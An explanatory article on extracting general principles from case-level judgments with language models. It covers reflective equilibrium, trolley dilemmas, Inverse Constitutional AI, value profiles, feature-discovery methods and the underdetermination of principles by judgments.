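# Extracting General Principles from Case-Level Preference Judgments with Language Models

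## Case judgments, principles and reflective equilibrium

People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state a general rule that covers it. A researcher can extract principles from case judgments by collecting a person's judgments about many cases and looking for general statements, in ordinary language, that would account for them. Philosophers have long done this by hand, mostly with their own judgments. Language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft these statements from the judgments of one person or thousands.

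Suppose a woman considers four dilemmas. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and she can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. She answers that pulling the switch is permissible. In the next case she can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path, and she answers that this is wrong. She also thinks it wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five people who will otherwise die. But she would allow the pilot of a failing plane to steer away from a crowded district towards a farm where one man is working. A language model receives the four cases with her answers and an instruction to explain them, and it returns this: "You may act to save the larger number, unless your plan uses someone's death as the means of saving the others." The sentence fits all four answers. (The woman is invented.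 The trolley cases are staples of moral philosophy.)

### Case judgments and principles

Each of the woman's answers is about one case and is called a case judgment, or verdict. The model's sentence is a principle, a general statement that implies or favours answers in many cases. Researchers call a short list of principles a constitution when they offer it to explain a set of judgments.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, judgments express the moral outlook a person actually has, and principles are candidate representations of that outlook. A principle has to generalise to more than one case, but a judgment can be general too. Someone may be firmly convinced, for example, that religious intolerance is always unjust. The model's sentence is therefore a hypothesis about the woman's outlook, and she has never asserted it. If she reads it and comes to believe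 it, it also becomes one of her general judgments, but fitting her four answers is not enough to make it one.

Researchers collect case judgments as single verdicts or pairwise choices. In a single verdict, a person sees one item and picks an answer from a fixed set, such as "permissible" or "wrong". *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) uses several datasets of this kind, including hate-speech labels with two possible answers, toxicity ratings with three, and about 199,000 moral judgments, also with three. In a pairwise choice, a person sees two options and picks the better one. The options may be two actions open to someone in a dilemma, but far more often they are two chatbot replies to the same request, because AI developers collect such choices in bulk.

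A pairwise choice only compares two options, so it carries different information from a verdict on whether an act is permissible. If a woman must choose between pushing a man to his death to save five people and letting the five die, and she lets them die, her choice doesn't show whether she thinks pushing is forbidden or merely worse, or whether she is happy with either option. A principle can therefore explain her choice just by favouring one option, without drawing the line between permissible and impermissible acts that it would need to explain verdicts.

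*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) criticizes pairwise data for recording each decision without the reason for it. It also warns that listing principles in a constitution does not settle conflicts between them. If a constitution contains both "save as many lives as you can" and "do not use people as means", someone still has to decide which principle takes priority in the footbridge case.

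### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium, which the political philosopher John Rawls set out in 1971, is a standard philosophical account of how principles and case judgments should influence each other. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a machine-learning paper that borrows the idea, describes it as a process in which a person keeps revising her principles and case judgments to remove inconsistencies until the two agree. The term also refers to the state reached at the end of that process.

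The process starts from considered judgments, which Rawls took to be the ones most likely to show a person's moral capacities without distortion. The person should be able to reach the right answer (reasonably well informed, for instance), be in a fit state to do so (neither frightened nor upset), and want to do so, with nothing to gain or lose from the result. Rawls also excluded judgments made with hesitation. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly lists haste, duress, self-interest, coercion and errors of thinking as things to screen out. If the woman gave her footbridge answer in three seconds at the end of a long survey, it was a case judgment but perhaps not a considered one, and a dataset that records only her answer will not show whether it was considered.

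Some philosophers don't want such a filter. David Lewis treated both intuitions and theories as opinions, held with varying firmness, and was willing to include them all. Joseph Raz objected specifically to the demand for confidence. He argued that a weakly held judgment will probably be given up during reflection, but that this is no reason to exclude it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the example of a person with far-right commitments who feels some faint pull towards equality and liberty. Excluding her hesitant judgments would remove the very ones that a good principle might have supported.

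The next step is to compare candidate principles with case judgments, and either can be revised when they conflict. Suppose the woman is given a fifth case, in which the large man is standing on a trapdoor and she can drop him onto the track by pulling a lever some distance away. The model's principle implies that this is wrong, since his death would again be the means of saving the five. If her own reaction is that pulling the lever is permissible, she could drop the principle or amend it to allow the lever. She could also keep the principle and conclude that her reaction was a mistake, perhaps because the distance made the killing feel less like killing, which philosophers call biting the bullet. The method does not determine in advance which she should choose. Rawls treated even firm moral convictions as open to revision, calling them "provisional fixed points".

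How much her judgments may change depends on which version of the method she follows. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she looks for principles that match her initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls and most of his successors endorse, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as psychological theories of how people judge. She may then revise any of her judgments. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the task, since in principle it requires considering every plausible alternative and every argument.

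The language model did a fairly small part of this work for the woman. It held her answers fixed and searched for a principle to fit them, and nothing in that step would lead her to reconsider an answer.

### Why researchers extract principles

Much of the research grew out of chatbot training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a statistical model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to give replies that the model scores highly. The method typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that even when developers publish the labels, nobody can feasibly understand or summarise their combined effect.

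Constitutional AI replaces human labels for harmful content with about ten written principles. A model uses a principle to criticise and rewrite its own replies, and a model then picks the better of two replies according to a principle. Developers train the chatbot on the results. Extraction reverses this process. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the choices between replies and looks for the short list of principles that would best enable a language model to reproduce those choices.

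The meaning of "constitution" has since broadened somewhat. Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues developed the method, published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The previous one was a list of standalone principles. The new one explains at length why the company wants the behaviour it describes, because the company believes a model needs the reasons to handle unfamiliar situations well. Research on extraction still uses the word to mean a short list of principles.

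One purpose of extraction is to audit preference data. Annotators have unintended biases, and a chatbot trained on their choices may acquire them. Findeis and colleagues had a language model propose 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out by hand those that looked like biases, and tested them on about 13,000 choices. One was a preference for replies formatted as numbered lists. In AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons that researchers use to evaluate chatbots, it applied to only about 12 percent of the pairs, but it matched the human choice in 73 percent of those. A developer can then check whether the replies with lists were in fact better.

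Other researchers want to describe individuals, because annotators disagree about what is offensive or which reply is better, and a single model of "human preference" averages out those disagreements. Sorensen and colleagues have a language model infer a value profile, a free-text description of one person's values, from that person's past ratings. A second model then uses the profile to predict how the person will rate something new. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, extracting three principles from 9 choices by one user and three from 12 choices by the other. Each constitution helped a model reproduce the choices of the user it was based on, but worked poorly for the other user. Because they had so few choices, they held none back for testing. The result is therefore evidence that the two users differed, but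 much weaker evidence that either constitution would predict its user's future choices.

A third use is to help people think about their own views. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), participants chose between actions in moral dilemmas. After a choice, they saw short statements of what the system would infer from it about their preferences, and could correct those statements. Much like the woman with her trapdoor, each participant had to decide whether to accept a candidate representation of their outlook.

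### Prediction, reasons and guidance

Someone who calls an extracted principle good may mean that it predicts the person's new judgments, that it states her actual reasons for the judgments she made, or that it should guide her judgments from now on. The woman's case shows how much these can differ. The table compares her five answers with what three principles imply. "No using" is the principle the model proposed. "No hands" allows her to save the larger number unless she has to lay hands on the person who dies. "Fewest deaths" requires her to do whatever leads to the fewest deaths.

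| Case | Her answer | No using | No hands | Fewest deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Footbridge | wrong | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| Surgeon | wrong | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| Pilot | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Trapdoor | permissible | wrong | permissible | permissible |

The first way to assess a principle is by how well it predicts her judgments. If she judges forty more dilemmas and "no using" gives her answer in thirty-six of them, it is a good principle by that measure. But in most dilemmas of this sort, whoever uses the victim as a means also has to touch him, so "no hands" would score about as well. Physical contact may have been what moved her all along. This is plausible, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Joshua Greene and colleagues in which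 cases like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than otherwise similar impersonal cases did. The trapdoor case separates using from touching, and her answer there counts against "no using". Without that case, the thirty-six correct predictions would have looked like evidence about her reasons.

A real annotator's choice can also fit more than one principle. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, describe a comparison in which a user had typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two chatbot replies both asked what this meant, and the annotator preferred the longer one. Her written explanation was about tone: the shorter reply struck her as a little snarky, and its request to rephrase the message in English seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only her choice might have guessed that she liked detail. Wojtowicz and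 colleagues note that people make guesses of this kind without effort. Told that a student chose Brown University over Penn State, we think of small classes, not alphabetical order. Background knowledge lets us rule out silly explanations, but not decide between sensible ones such as detail and tone. Findeis and colleagues write that the principles their method extracts correlate with annotators' choices, but that they cannot validate whether the annotators used them.

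Suppose the woman learns that contact really was her reason. "No hands" then both predicts and explains her answers, but she may still reject it, because she doubts that it matters morally whether she kills a man with her hands or with a lever. Peter Singer has argued along these lines that our horror at the footbridge is an evolved response to killing at close quarters, and that the method of killing has no moral significance of its own. If that persuades her, she has reason to stop relying on the principle that best describes her judgments.

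"Fewest deaths" disagrees with two of her first four answers and was never her reason for any answer. Wide reflective equilibrium still allows a person to adopt a principle that conflicts with her judgments, if she finds it compelling on reflection, and to revise the judgments to fit. She might therefore come to accept "fewest deaths", and counting how many of her old answers it matches could not show that she should not.

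Which of these matters most depends on what the principle is for. A principle that only predicts judgments can still be very useful to an auditor, or to a company that wants to guess a user's next choice. For example, some of the constitutions that Findeis and colleagues extracted from AlpacaEval included a preference for verbose or redundant replies. The annotators probably did not follow this preference consciously, but it is still worth investigating because a chatbot trained on the data could learn it. Someone who hopes to understand or improve her own moral views needs more than prediction, and a principle's high score on new cases is at best a reason for her to take it seriously.

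## How language models extract principles from judgments

Inverse Constitutional AI turns a set of pairwise choices into a constitution of at most *n* principles, and several later methods revise it. Findeis and colleagues define the task as an optimisation problem. Let O be the choices that people originally made, and let M(c) be the choices that a language model M makes on the same pairs when its instructions include the constitution c. The goal is to

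maximise agreement(O, M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n,

where |c| is the number of principles in c. Agreement, or reconstruction accuracy, is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices coincide. If people judged 100 pairs of replies and M picks the same reply as they did in 71 of them, the agreement is 71 percent.

Because the score's definition includes the model M, a high score is not always due to the principles. A model that already shares the annotators' preferences will tend to agree with them even without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues list this among the method's limits and say that the score is most useful for constitutions that differ from the model's own preferences.

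### From comparisons to a constitution

The algorithm cannot search every possible list of English sentences, so it proposes candidate principles and tests them, much as older rule-learning methods did.

The algorithm begins by showing a language model, the discoverer, a single comparison: two texts and the choice a person made between them. The discoverer proposes principles that would explain the choice, worded as instructions such as "select the more polite output". By default, the algorithm uses two different prompts for each comparison and takes several principles from each answer. The prompts affect, for instance, whether the principles are specific or general. The algorithm handles each comparison separately. With three principles per prompt, a hundred comparisons would yield 600 candidate principles.

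Many of these candidates will be near-duplicates. To thin them out, an embedding model converts each one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. K-means, a standard grouping method, then sorts the candidates into k clusters, and the algorithm keeps one principle from each cluster at random. A good principle that shares a cluster with forty others therefore has a one in 41 chance of being tested. A higher k leaves more principles to test in the next step, but Findeis and colleagues warn against setting k too low.

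In the test, a language model, called the annotator model, reads each pair of texts together with a batch of the surviving principles. For each principle, it answers whether the principle favours the first text, favours the second, or is not relevant. The algorithm compares these votes with the human annotators' choices and counts how often each principle was right, wrong or not relevant.

The last step discards principles that do not help reconstruct the choices. It also discards those relevant to fewer than 10 percent of the pairs by default, since these may be too narrow to generalise. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top n. The resulting constitution may repeat one principle, such as "be concise", in several wordings. To get more variety, a user can take a longer list from the top of the ranking, cluster it again and keep the best principle in each cluster.

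Findeis and colleagues also ran the algorithm with parts of it removed. Removing the test and the filter hurt by far the most. Performance fell on all four datasets, and on those with reversed preferences the constitutions did no better than guessing. Asking for only one principle with one neutral prompt lowered performance slightly. Removing the deduplication steps hurt on two datasets and helped on the other two, perhaps because repetition makes a model more likely to follow a principle it would otherwise tend not to follow. These results suggest that the discoverer's explanations are plausible guesses, and that most of their value comes from checking them against the choices.

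### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage, which Findeis and colleagues call relevance, is the share of cases to which the annotator model holds a principle to apply. Accuracy is the share of those cases in which the principle's vote matches the person's choice. For a principle that is right on r cases, wrong on w and silent on s:

- coverage = (r + w) / (r + w + s)
- accuracy = r / (r + w)
- net score = r − w

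Suppose a man makes choices in ten dilemmas, and the discoverer proposes two principles. P is "choose the option that helps more people", and Q is "choose the option that keeps a promise". In cases 7 and 8 he keeps a promise to a friend although he could help more people by breaking it.

| Cases | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | silent |
| 6 | right | right |
| 7 and 8 | wrong | right |
| 9 and 10 | silent | silent |

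| Principle | Right | Wrong | Silent | Coverage | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | +4 |
| Q | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | +3 |

The ranking puts P first. If the constitution has room for only one principle, Q disappears, although Q was never wrong.

The rule subtracts a principle's wrong votes from its right ones, so silence doesn't affect the score. This would be the right way to choose a single principle if a coin flip settled every case on which the principle was silent. P would then reproduce 6 + 1 = 7 of the man's choices on average, and Q would reproduce 3 + 3.5 = 6.5. In general, a principle with r right votes, w wrong votes and s silences over N cases would get r + s/2 cases right on average. This equals (N + r − w)/2, so it rises and falls with the net score, r − w.

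But in practice, when no principle is relevant, a language model applying the constitution falls back on its own preferences, which may be much more accurate than a coin flip. Suppose it agrees with the man on 80 percent of the cases that no principle covers. P then leads to 6 + 1.6 = 7.6 correct answers and Q to 3 + 5.6 = 8.6, so the ranking has kept the worse principle. P and Q do equally well when the model's own preferences are right 60 percent of the time. For data such as AlpacaEval, where the model agreed strongly with the human choices without any constitution, a principle that applies to few cases but is reliable may therefore be more useful than one that applies to many but is less reliable.

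The ranking also scores each principle separately, but the stated goal is about the whole constitution. If the constitution has room for two principles, it will include both P and Q. A model that lets promises override numbers will then get eight cases right and none wrong, with two left open, while a model that lets numbers override promises will get cases 7 and 8 wrong. The votes the algorithm has already collected contain the information needed to choose between these orderings, but the ranking doesn't use it.

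Ten cases are still too few to support either principle. Q's perfect record rests on three cases, and a worthless principle that applied to three cases would get them all right one time in eight. If the discoverer had proposed 400 such principles, about 50 would have perfect records by luck. P is hardly safer, since guessing gets at least six out of eight right about one time in seven.

Broad but inaccurate principles can also outrank narrower, more accurate ones in real data. Findeis and colleagues tested a principle favouring overly lengthy replies on 5,115 choices from Chatbot Arena. It applied to 97 percent of the pairs and was right in 57 percent of those. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to 45.5 percent of the pairs and was right in 62 percent of those. The net score per hundred pairs is about +14 for length and +11 for lists, so length would rank first.

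The 10 percent filter has a similar effect on rare cases. If four dilemmas in a hundred involve torture and a woman refuses it every time, the filter discards "never torture" before the ranking begins. She may care about this principle most, but how often it applies depends on who wrote the dilemmas.

### Describing one person

Sorensen and colleagues use a value profile in ordinary language, without the list or the votes. Their method has the structure of an autoencoder, a pair of models in which one compresses information and the other tries to recover it from the compressed version, here the value profile.

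Sorensen and colleagues split each person's ratings at random into two parts. The encoder, a prompted language model, reads the first part and writes a profile of the values that would explain those ratings. The decoder, a second language model, reads the profile along with an item from the other part and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Training adjusts the decoder to give more probability to the answer the person chose. The penalty for each item is −log p, where p is the probability the decoder gave to that answer. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.22 when p is 0.8 and about 1.61 when p is 0.2, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. The researchers train the decoder on half of the raters and test it on the other half, so the test measures how well it interprets profiles of new people.

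The encoder is left untrained, partly because prompted models already wrote informative profiles and partly to keep the profiles readable. Training the encoder and decoder together could have led the encoder to use wording that helped the decoder but meant little to people.

A trained decoder also learns how people in general answer a given item, so it would predict fairly well without a profile. Sorensen and colleagues therefore train another decoder that receives no information about the rater, and they measure a profile's value by how much it improves on that decoder's predictions. On the four larger datasets, the best profiles preserved more than 70 percent of the improvement that a decoder got from reading the rater's earlier ratings directly.

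This produces a single score for the whole profile. Suppose a profile describes a woman as protective of free speech, suspicious of authority and gentle towards children. If it predicts her ratings well, the score does not show whether all three traits helped or only one did. Inverse Constitutional AI can at least report a separate record for each principle.

The same method can sort people into groups. Sorensen and colleagues sample 100 profiles and use the decoder to predict how a person matching each profile would rate every item. They then look for the two, four or eight profiles that best account for everyone's ratings when each rater is assigned to the closest fit. This works even if raters have no items in common, whereas older ways of grouping raters by their answers usually require some overlap.

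### Candidates that are too specific

In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) ran Inverse Constitutional AI and found that many of the candidate principles were specific to the comparison they came from. One was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). Later steps can discard such a principle but cannot rewrite it. The algorithm also picks a principle at random from each cluster, so it may keep the hot-sauce principle and discard a more general one before testing either.

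The first revision uses a new prompt to request more general principles from the discoverer, and the algorithm now keeps the principle closest to the centre of each cluster. Selecting principles this way should remove the oddest candidates, although the most typical principle in a cluster may not be the most accurate.

The second revision changes the discoverer's input. Henneking and Beger assume that the reason for a choice lies in the difference between the two replies, so they subtract the embedding of one reply from that of the other. They do this with three embedding models, for content, style and sentiment, and cluster the differences from each. From the tightest and best-separated clusters they choose sets of three comparisons, and the discoverer looks for principles behind all three at once. A principle specific to one comparison, such as one about hot sauce, is unlikely to fit all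 three. The comparisons in a set may not share a principle, but on artificial data, where Henneking and Beger knew which principle lay behind each choice, at least two of the three did in each of the five best sets.

The gains depended on how clear the preferences were. Henneking and Beger tested one set of comparisons in which the two replies were rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Constitutions from the original algorithm reproduced 71.2 percent of 500 held-out choices, compared with 73.8 percent for the first revision and 76.2 percent for the second. On ordinary comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where the replies often differ only subtly, all three versions scored between 60 and 61 percent. Where ratings were available, a much simpler change worked at least as well. Adding the ratings to the first revision's prompt raised its score from 73.8 to 76.8 percent.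 The ratings apparently helped by showing how strong each preference was, information that is missing from the choice alone.

### Finding features before naming them

All of these methods rely on a language model to propose the right explanation when it reads some judgments, and later tests can't recover an explanation it never proposed. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by looking for differences between the replies before they consider which reply people chose or ask for any explanation.

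They also start from the difference between the embeddings of two replies. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each difference from a fixed set of features, using only a few at a time. Movva and colleagues give it 32 features and let it use about four per pair. At this point each feature is only a column of numbers, one for each pair, with a positive value when the first reply has more of the feature and a negative value when the second does.

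A language model names each feature by looking at five pairs in which the feature is strong and describing what distinguishes the replies, for example "uses emojis". A second model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which reply fits the description better. Movva and colleagues use the term "fidelity" for the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. They repeat the naming with different examples, keep the best description, and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.

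On average, about 20 of the 32 features survived, compared with about 5 with principal component analysis, an older way of breaking data into components. But mean fidelity was only 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. So the descriptions are often loose, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading the underlying examples before relying on them.

Only then do the human choices come in. For each named feature, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

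Pr(first reply chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the replies, and the function σ converts any number into a probability. The constant α sets a baseline, and γ measures the effect of length. A positive β means that people tend to choose the reply with more of the feature, even after allowing for length. If β were 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature would raise the odds of being chosen by about half. In the Chatbot Arena data, refusing the user's request lowered a reply's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In Movva and colleagues' own comparison, their method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI. These include a preference in Chatbot Arena for harmful content over refusals, which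 Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

Separating the features from the choices also shows which preferences a dataset can measure. If both options in every dilemma break a promise, the answers contain no information about promises, however many people take part. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, which sampled replies from 21 models, the replies differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, which had one model write four replies with diverse values, they differed more in substance, so choices between them would reveal more about people's values.

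A well-measured feature can still produce a misleading principle. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's predicted chance of winning by 34 points. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users were asking. The annotators probably disliked the digression, so the principle "prefer replies that ignore the environment" would probably misstate their preference. The method can't easily reveal this by itself because it embeds the replies without the request. Adding the request had not improved its predictions, but it might have improved the explanation.

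### Debate among personas

A person who prefers one short story to another may like its voice, find its ending weak and decide that the voice matters more. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar et al., 2026) argues that a single pass over such a comparison misses much of this reasoning. Its method uses a structured debate in which several personas offer competing rationales for the choice, then derives principles from all the rationales.

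They then apply the principles with either a language model or a decision tree, which is a series of questions where each answer determines the next step. For the man with the ten dilemmas, the first question could be whether exactly one option keeps a promise. If so, the tree selects that option, and if not, it selects the one that helps more people. This reproduces eight of his choices and leaves two open, which neither P nor Q could do alone. A list that put promises first would give the same answers if the model applied it strictly in order. The tree's advantage is that it fixes the order, whereas a model given a list of principles may prioritize them differently.

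Kingslin and colleagues report better average predictions on two benchmarks of creative preferences than they obtained from earlier principle-based methods or from prompting a model to deliberate. They also report that language models preferred the resulting constitutions. This is weaker evidence, because a model may favor a constitution for being more complete or better written. The debate produces more hypotheses about the choice but no new information about the person who made it. Bell and colleagues get such information more directly, from the annotators' written reasons.

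### Choices that every pipeline makes

Each method has to settle how many cases the discoverer reads at once, whose judgments to combine and what form the result should take.

| Method | Read together | Whose judgments | Result | What gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis and colleagues) | one comparison | a group or one person | ranked list | language model |
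| Value profiles (Sorensen and colleagues) | one person's ratings | one person | description | trained decoder |
| Second revision (Henneking and Beger) | three similar comparisons | a group | list | language model |
| Sparse autoencoder (Movva and colleagues) | whole dataset, then five pairs per name | a group, with optional individual weights | named features with weights | logistic regression |
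| Democratic ICAI (Kingslin and colleagues) | one comparison, several rationales | a group | list | language model or decision tree |

Reading one case at a time makes it much harder to find moral principles. In the trolley example, an algorithm that read only the woman's footbridge answer might well propose "do not kill", which her answer about the switch contradicts. Without comparing the two cases, it could find the principle against using someone's death as a means only by luck. Grouping similar choices may not help much either, because the informative cases look alike but receive different answers.

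Pooling people's judgments gives the test more data but can hide disagreement. If half the annotators like short replies and the other half like long ones, "select the shorter reply" will have a net score near zero and be discarded, even though it describes half the annotators perfectly. Findeis and colleagues ran their algorithm separately on two groups of PRISM annotators, born in different regions, whose opinions of particular chatbots differed from the average. One group's constitutions favoured concise replies, and the other's often favoured more detailed ones. Separating people or groups soon leaves very little data for each, and these constitutions came from just 30 and 80 comparisons, with none held back for testing.

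Movva and colleagues compromise by letting each annotator's weight on a feature vary around the group's average. They start a new person at the average and adjust her weights as she makes choices, so they need only a handful of choices to begin. In Community Alignment, the preference for lists over paragraphs varied most between annotators. Annotators preferred lists overall, but the model estimated that 18 percent preferred paragraphs.

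People can check, edit or delete the items in a list one at a time. A description can include conditions and priorities, such as "he tries to help as many people as he can, but not by breaking his word", though it is harder to test piece by piece. Weights and decision trees make the trade-offs explicit, and a computer can apply them without interpreting how the principles fit together, but they are harder for the person to assess. The man can say whether he puts keeping his word before helping more people, but he would struggle to say whether his weight on promises should be 0.4 or 0.6.

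## Why a finite set of judgments fits many principles

A set of judgments can rule out many principles, but several incompatible ones usually still fit it equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination. "No using" and "no hands" both fitted the woman's first four answers about trolleys, and it took a fifth case to separate them. We can count the other rivals in a simple model.

### Counting the rules that fit

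Suppose that only five features of a dilemma matter to the person judging it, and that each is either present or absent. They are whether the agent uses the victim as a means, whether she pushes him herself, whether her own life is at stake, whether he would have died anyway, and whether she is redirecting an existing danger. These features combine to give 2^5 = 32 kinds of case. A rule labels each kind either permissible or wrong, so there are 2^32 possible rules, or about 4.3 billion.

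Each verdict on a new kind of case eliminates half of the rules that are left. With k features and verdicts on m different kinds of case, the number of rules that still fit perfectly is

2^(2^k − m).

If k is 5 and m is 20, 2^12, or 4,096, rules fit her judgments. For each of the twelve kinds of case she has not judged, half of these rules imply that the act is permissible and half that it is wrong. If every rule was equally likely at the start, her twenty answers do not help predict her judgment of a twenty-first kind of case.

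More features make this much worse. Ten features produce 1,024 kinds of case, and a thousand verdicts on different kinds would still leave nearly 17 million rules. The formula can also undercount the remaining rules, because it assumes that the researcher knows which features matter, that the woman makes no mistakes, and that each of her verdicts concerns a different kind of case. Asking her to choose between pairs of options increases the number of possible questions, since 32 kinds of option form 496 pairs, although if she is consistent, her answers about some pairs settle others.

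Most of the 4,096 rules are long lists of cases that nobody would call principles. A researcher might consider only rules on which an act is wrong exactly when it has a certain combination of features. Such a rule can require, exclude or ignore each of the five features, so there are 3^5 = 243 of them. This restriction discards nearly all of the 4.3 billion rules before the woman has judged anything. It may be sensible, but it doesn't come from her answers. It also doesn't help when two features always occur together. If the agent pushes the victim in exactly the dilemmas where she uses him, even a thousand verdicts could not distinguish a rule about using from a rule about pushing.

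### Using people and pushing them

The two best-known trolley cases have this defect. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) notes that most people approve of sacrificing one person for five by pulling a switch, but not by pushing someone off a footbridge. "Do not use a person as a means" fits both verdicts, because the man pushed off the footbridge stops the trolley with his body, whereas the man on the side track contributes nothing to saving the five.

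"Do not harm by personal force" fits them too. Greene and colleagues count a force as personal when the agent's own muscles generate the force that hits the victim, as when she shoves him with her hands or a pole. If she opens a trapdoor under him, gravity supplies the force. Personal force differs slightly from the physical contact in "no hands", since she can push him with a pole without touching him.

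Other cases separate the two principles:

| Case | What happens to the one person | No using | No personal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley hits him on a side track | permissible | permissible |
| Footbridge | The agent pushes him in front of the trolley | wrong | wrong |
| Trapdoor | The agent drops him in front of the trolley with a switch | wrong | permissible |
| Loop | His body stops the trolley on a side track that leads back to the five | wrong | permissible |
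| Collision | The agent knocks him off a bridge while running to reach the switch | permissible | wrong |

Greene and colleagues first compared four versions of the footbridge case. People in New York and Boston each read one version and rated the act on a nine-point scale, with 72 to 160 people per version. Pushing the man with a pole was not significantly more acceptable than pushing him by hand. Ratings also did not differ significantly between opening a trapdoor from beside him and opening it from far away. But people found the trapdoor more acceptable than the pole, by 0.4 standard deviations.

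A smaller study of 91 people had a similar result. In its scenario, the agent could reach five drowning swimmers only by getting a passenger off a speedboat, and the passenger could not swim. On a scale where 1 meant forbidden and 4 permissible, the average rating was 2.28 for pushing the passenger by hand, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he fell off. If the woman is like these people, "no hands" was close to her reason but not quite right, and she would also object to the pole.

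The next experiment varied force and intention together, with 366 participants again judging one case each. Some read the loop case, and others read a version in which a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley, so his death is only a side effect. If "no using" were the whole explanation, the loop case should have seemed worse than the weight version. If "no personal force" were the whole explanation, the collision case should have seemed worse than both. Ratings of these three cases did not differ significantly. People gave clearly lower ratings only to a fourth case, in which the agent deliberately pushes a man off a narrow bridge to get past him to the switch.

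Greene and colleagues concluded that personal force matters only when the agent intends the harm. "Do not intentionally harm someone by personal force" also fits the original two verdicts, but a researcher deciding between "no using" and "no personal force" might never have considered it. It also differs from "no using" with a condition added, because it can apply to the man on the narrow bridge, who is in the agent's way but isn't being used.

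Their reanalysis of 19 older dilemmas complicates this. Intended harm seemed worse than harm as a side effect even without personal force (average ratings of 3.58 and 4.25), and the gap was wider with personal force (2.92 and 4.53). These averages cannot show which principle any one person follows, because they could arise in at least two ways. Everyone might dislike intended harm and dislike it more when it involves personal force, or some people might object to all intended harm and others only to intended harm that involves personal force.

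*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Personal force made sacrifices less acceptable in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. The evidence that personal force interacts with intention was clear in the Western group and inconclusive in the Eastern group. In the Southern group, it depended on the dilemma and on whether the analysis included people who already knew the trolley problem. The main analysis excluded about 81 percent of participants, which left the Eastern and Southern groups well short of their planned size, so the inconclusive results are weak evidence that people there judge differently.

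*Moral judgment reloaded* reports that people accept a sacrifice more readily when the agent's own life is at stake and when the victim would have died anyway. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* suggests that the most important feature may be whether the agent deflects an existing threat. These three features, together with intention and personal force, are the five in the counting example. The two standard cases cover only two of the 32 combinations.

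Even a well-established effect can have several explanations. In an example from *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, a driver can swerve into an old lady, or into a scaffold that collapses and kills her. People are more willing to accept swerving into the scaffold. They may feel a stronger aversion to harm when the car hits her directly, a stronger pull towards saving lives when it doesn't, or both. All three explanations predict the same judgments.

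### Goodman's riddle and Kripke's sceptic

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the problem affects all reasoning from past cases to new ones. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain future date and green, or not examined before then and blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue. The evidence fits both generalisations, but nobody believes that all emeralds are grue.

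Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to dismiss it, because which predicates need a date depends on the language. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green". Learning from experience therefore requires a distinction between predicates that we can extend to new cases and those we can't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains. Goodman based the distinction on how entrenched a predicate is. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, argues that this does not solve the problem.

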